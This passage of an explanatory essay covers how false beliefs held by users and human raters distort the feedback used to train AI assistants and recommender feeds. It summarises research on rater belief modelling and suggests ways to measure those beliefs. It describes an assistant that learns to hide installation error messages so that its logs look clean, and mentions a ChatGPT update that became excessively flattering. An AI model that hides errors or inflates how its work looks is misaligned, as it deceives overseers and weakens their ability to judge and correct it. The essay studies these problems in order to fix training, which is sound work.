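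These beliefs affect the record a company sees. Some users open a new chat to "reset" an assistant stuck on a bad instruction. A company that counts conversations without complaints as successes would include the abandoned one. By contrast, *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes users who referred to earlier sessions that the model could not access. One asked the model to repeat a message they had given it before. These requests look vague, but the users thought they had already supplied the details.

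A thumbs-down is even harder to interpret because the user may expect it to improve the next answer, adjust their own account, alert an employee or train a future model for everyone. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and found that 76% had used the thumbs buttons but only 29% had written an explanation, so most of this feedback comes without a reason.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can have large effects. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) recount OpenAI's report that a 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, partly because of a training signal that drew on thumbs ratings. They also examined the feedback tools of 32 AI products and found that the tools were often hard to discover, used unclear terms and offered users little in return.

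### Raters who see only part of what an AI did

Companies also train assistants on the judgements of raters, who may have false beliefs about what they are judging. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. Some rewarded the hand because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. These beliefs are about what has already happened, whereas dynamics beliefs are about what an action will lead to. The two are connected because raters infer what they cannot see from how they think the AI and its surroundings behave.

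Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees an observation o, such as a log file, and assigns a probability B(s|o) to each sequence of events s that might have produced it. If G(s) is the real value of those events to the rater, then with a choice noise of 1

log-odds of preferring o to o' = Σ B(s|o)G(s) − Σ B(s|o')G(s).

Standard training assumes that the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, when comparisons are unlimited and events fully determine what the rater observes, this training favours the AI whose behaviour looks best to the rater. If that behaviour is not really the best, the AI must show what they call deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the AI causes raters to overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best AI. In overjustification, it gives up real value so that raters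 underestimate it less.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" illustrates deceptive inflation with an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose a visible error is worth −4 to the rater, skipping the installation is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5. An empty log could mean either that the assistant skipped the installation or that it hid an error. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden error values the empty log at −1 and prefers it to the visible error, so the assistant learns to hide its errors. In the paper's example of overjustification, an assistant fills the log with unwanted detail because the rater would otherwise doubt that it had done the work.

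Knowing the rater's belief helps, but may not be enough. In the example, a learner that knows about the 20% still has only one equation for the empty log,

0.8 × value of skipping + 0.2 × value of a hidden error = −1.

The values 0 and −5 satisfy it, and so do −2.5 and 5, which would make a hidden error desirable. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, even when the belief is known exactly, comparisons determine G only up to a constant and any change that some reward on states could produce and that averages to zero under the rater's belief for every observation. They also prove that when the constant is the only remaining ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes at most a proportional error in G.

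They tested this on four small simulated cases. Standard training never produced the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the rater's belief produced it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback was not enough to determine the rater's values.

No rater forms probabilities over every possible sequence of events in a large system. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs by a few features that the rater thinks are present. If the rater believes that feature k is present in o to degree ε_k(o) and gives it value R_k, their score is

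score(o) = Σ ε_k(o) R_k.

The learner infers the values R_k from the scores and applies them to the features actually present. This gives the right answer if every real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations the rater believed they saw.

In one of their examples, a rater reads computer code and overlooks a security hole. If the rater never notices a hole in any sample, the learner can't infer from the scores how much the rater minds one. Adding one sample in which the rater notices a hole solves the problem. Suppose working code is worth 3 to the rater, who scores that sample −7. The learner infers that a hole is worth −10, and can correct the score of the code where the rater missed the hole from 3 to −7.

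This correction requires knowing what the rater noticed, and a company will rarely know that exactly. Lang and Forré show that the company can use a broader model instead, if that model can represent every combination of real values and scores that the true model can, and if the scores leave no ambiguity about the real values within it. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI system, but did not test this, so it remains unclear where the knowledge of raters' beliefs will come from.

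### Using the designs on a working platform

A platform could assign goals to paid testers, much as Reddy and colleagues did with Lunar Lander. It could give each tester a blank account and a bonus worth 1 for every jazz song among the next ten songs. If a tester presses like on a jazz song with log-odds of 2, they believe that the like will bring two more jazz songs. The cost is mainly wages and test accounts, and ordinary users would notice nothing. However, testers paid to steer a blank account may think more about the algorithm than people do when they spend an evening watching videos. Cen and colleagues left participants to follow their own tastes, so their data cannot be used to measure beliefs in this way.

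Alternatively, the platform could ask, "If you watch this to the end, how many of your next ten videos will be like it?" The platform can run its own algorithm for both watching and skipping, so it can check, and pay for, predictions about actions the user did not take. Each question interrupts the user and takes some computing. People also learn from the question that what they watch affects their recommendations, so the platform should ask only a small random sample of users and analyse their later clicks separately. Researchers have mostly asked about feeds in general terms, but Vafa and colleagues' participants each gave 15 pairs of numerical predictions about a language model in a median of 12 minutes.

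Cen and colleagues tried randomised explanations, a design similar to the experiments in which economists gave students accurate earnings figures. If the person who skips cat videos believed an explanation that views do not affect the feed, their log-odds of watching would rise from −1 to 1, which is the video's real value to them. If they only half believed it and still expected two extra cat videos, the log-odds would be 0 and they would appear indifferent to the platform.

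On a live platform the explanation also has to be true, so the company would need to run a version of the feed that really ignored views. The two versions would soon show people different videos, but comparing reactions to the first few videos after the explanation would avoid most of this problem. The company would also give up some of the data it uses for recommendations and reveal how the feed works to people who want to manipulate it.

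A switch labelled "don't count this view" would make the effect of watching visible without a long explanation. Some of the people Cen and colleagues surveyed already use private browsing for this purpose, but they choose it for things they want to hide, so what they watch there is not typical. The platform could instead offer the switch on randomly chosen videos. Using those views to recommend more cat videos would break the platform's promise, but with users' consent it could use them to estimate how much people hold back in general. A preview of the feed with and without a like would reveal more, but the platform would have to compute two feeds each time. The interface with visible seams was a step in this direction, although the researchers built it to prompt discussion rather than to estimate preferences.

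For assistants, the equivalent is a list of what the system has remembered, with buttons to edit or delete each item. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees wanted this kind of control. A thumbs-down can't have a visible effect if it is only used to train a later model along with millions of other ratings. The company could still say so beside the button, which would at least stop people from pressing it to fix the current conversation. Frik and colleagues tested the usability of a new feedback tool with 13 eBay users, but didn't test whether it corrected anyone's beliefs.

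The company can show raters the hidden part of the record. Lang and colleagues mention mixing expensive judgements based on everything the AI did with cheaper ones based on part of it. The company could also use this mixture to measure raters' beliefs. If a rater who sees full records scores a skipped installation 0 and a hidden error −5, their score of −1 for an empty log implies that they thought the probability of a hidden error was 0.2. Reading full records takes time, but raters would need to read only enough of them for the company to learn what they assume when they see an empty log, provided they assume the same thing in their ordinary work.
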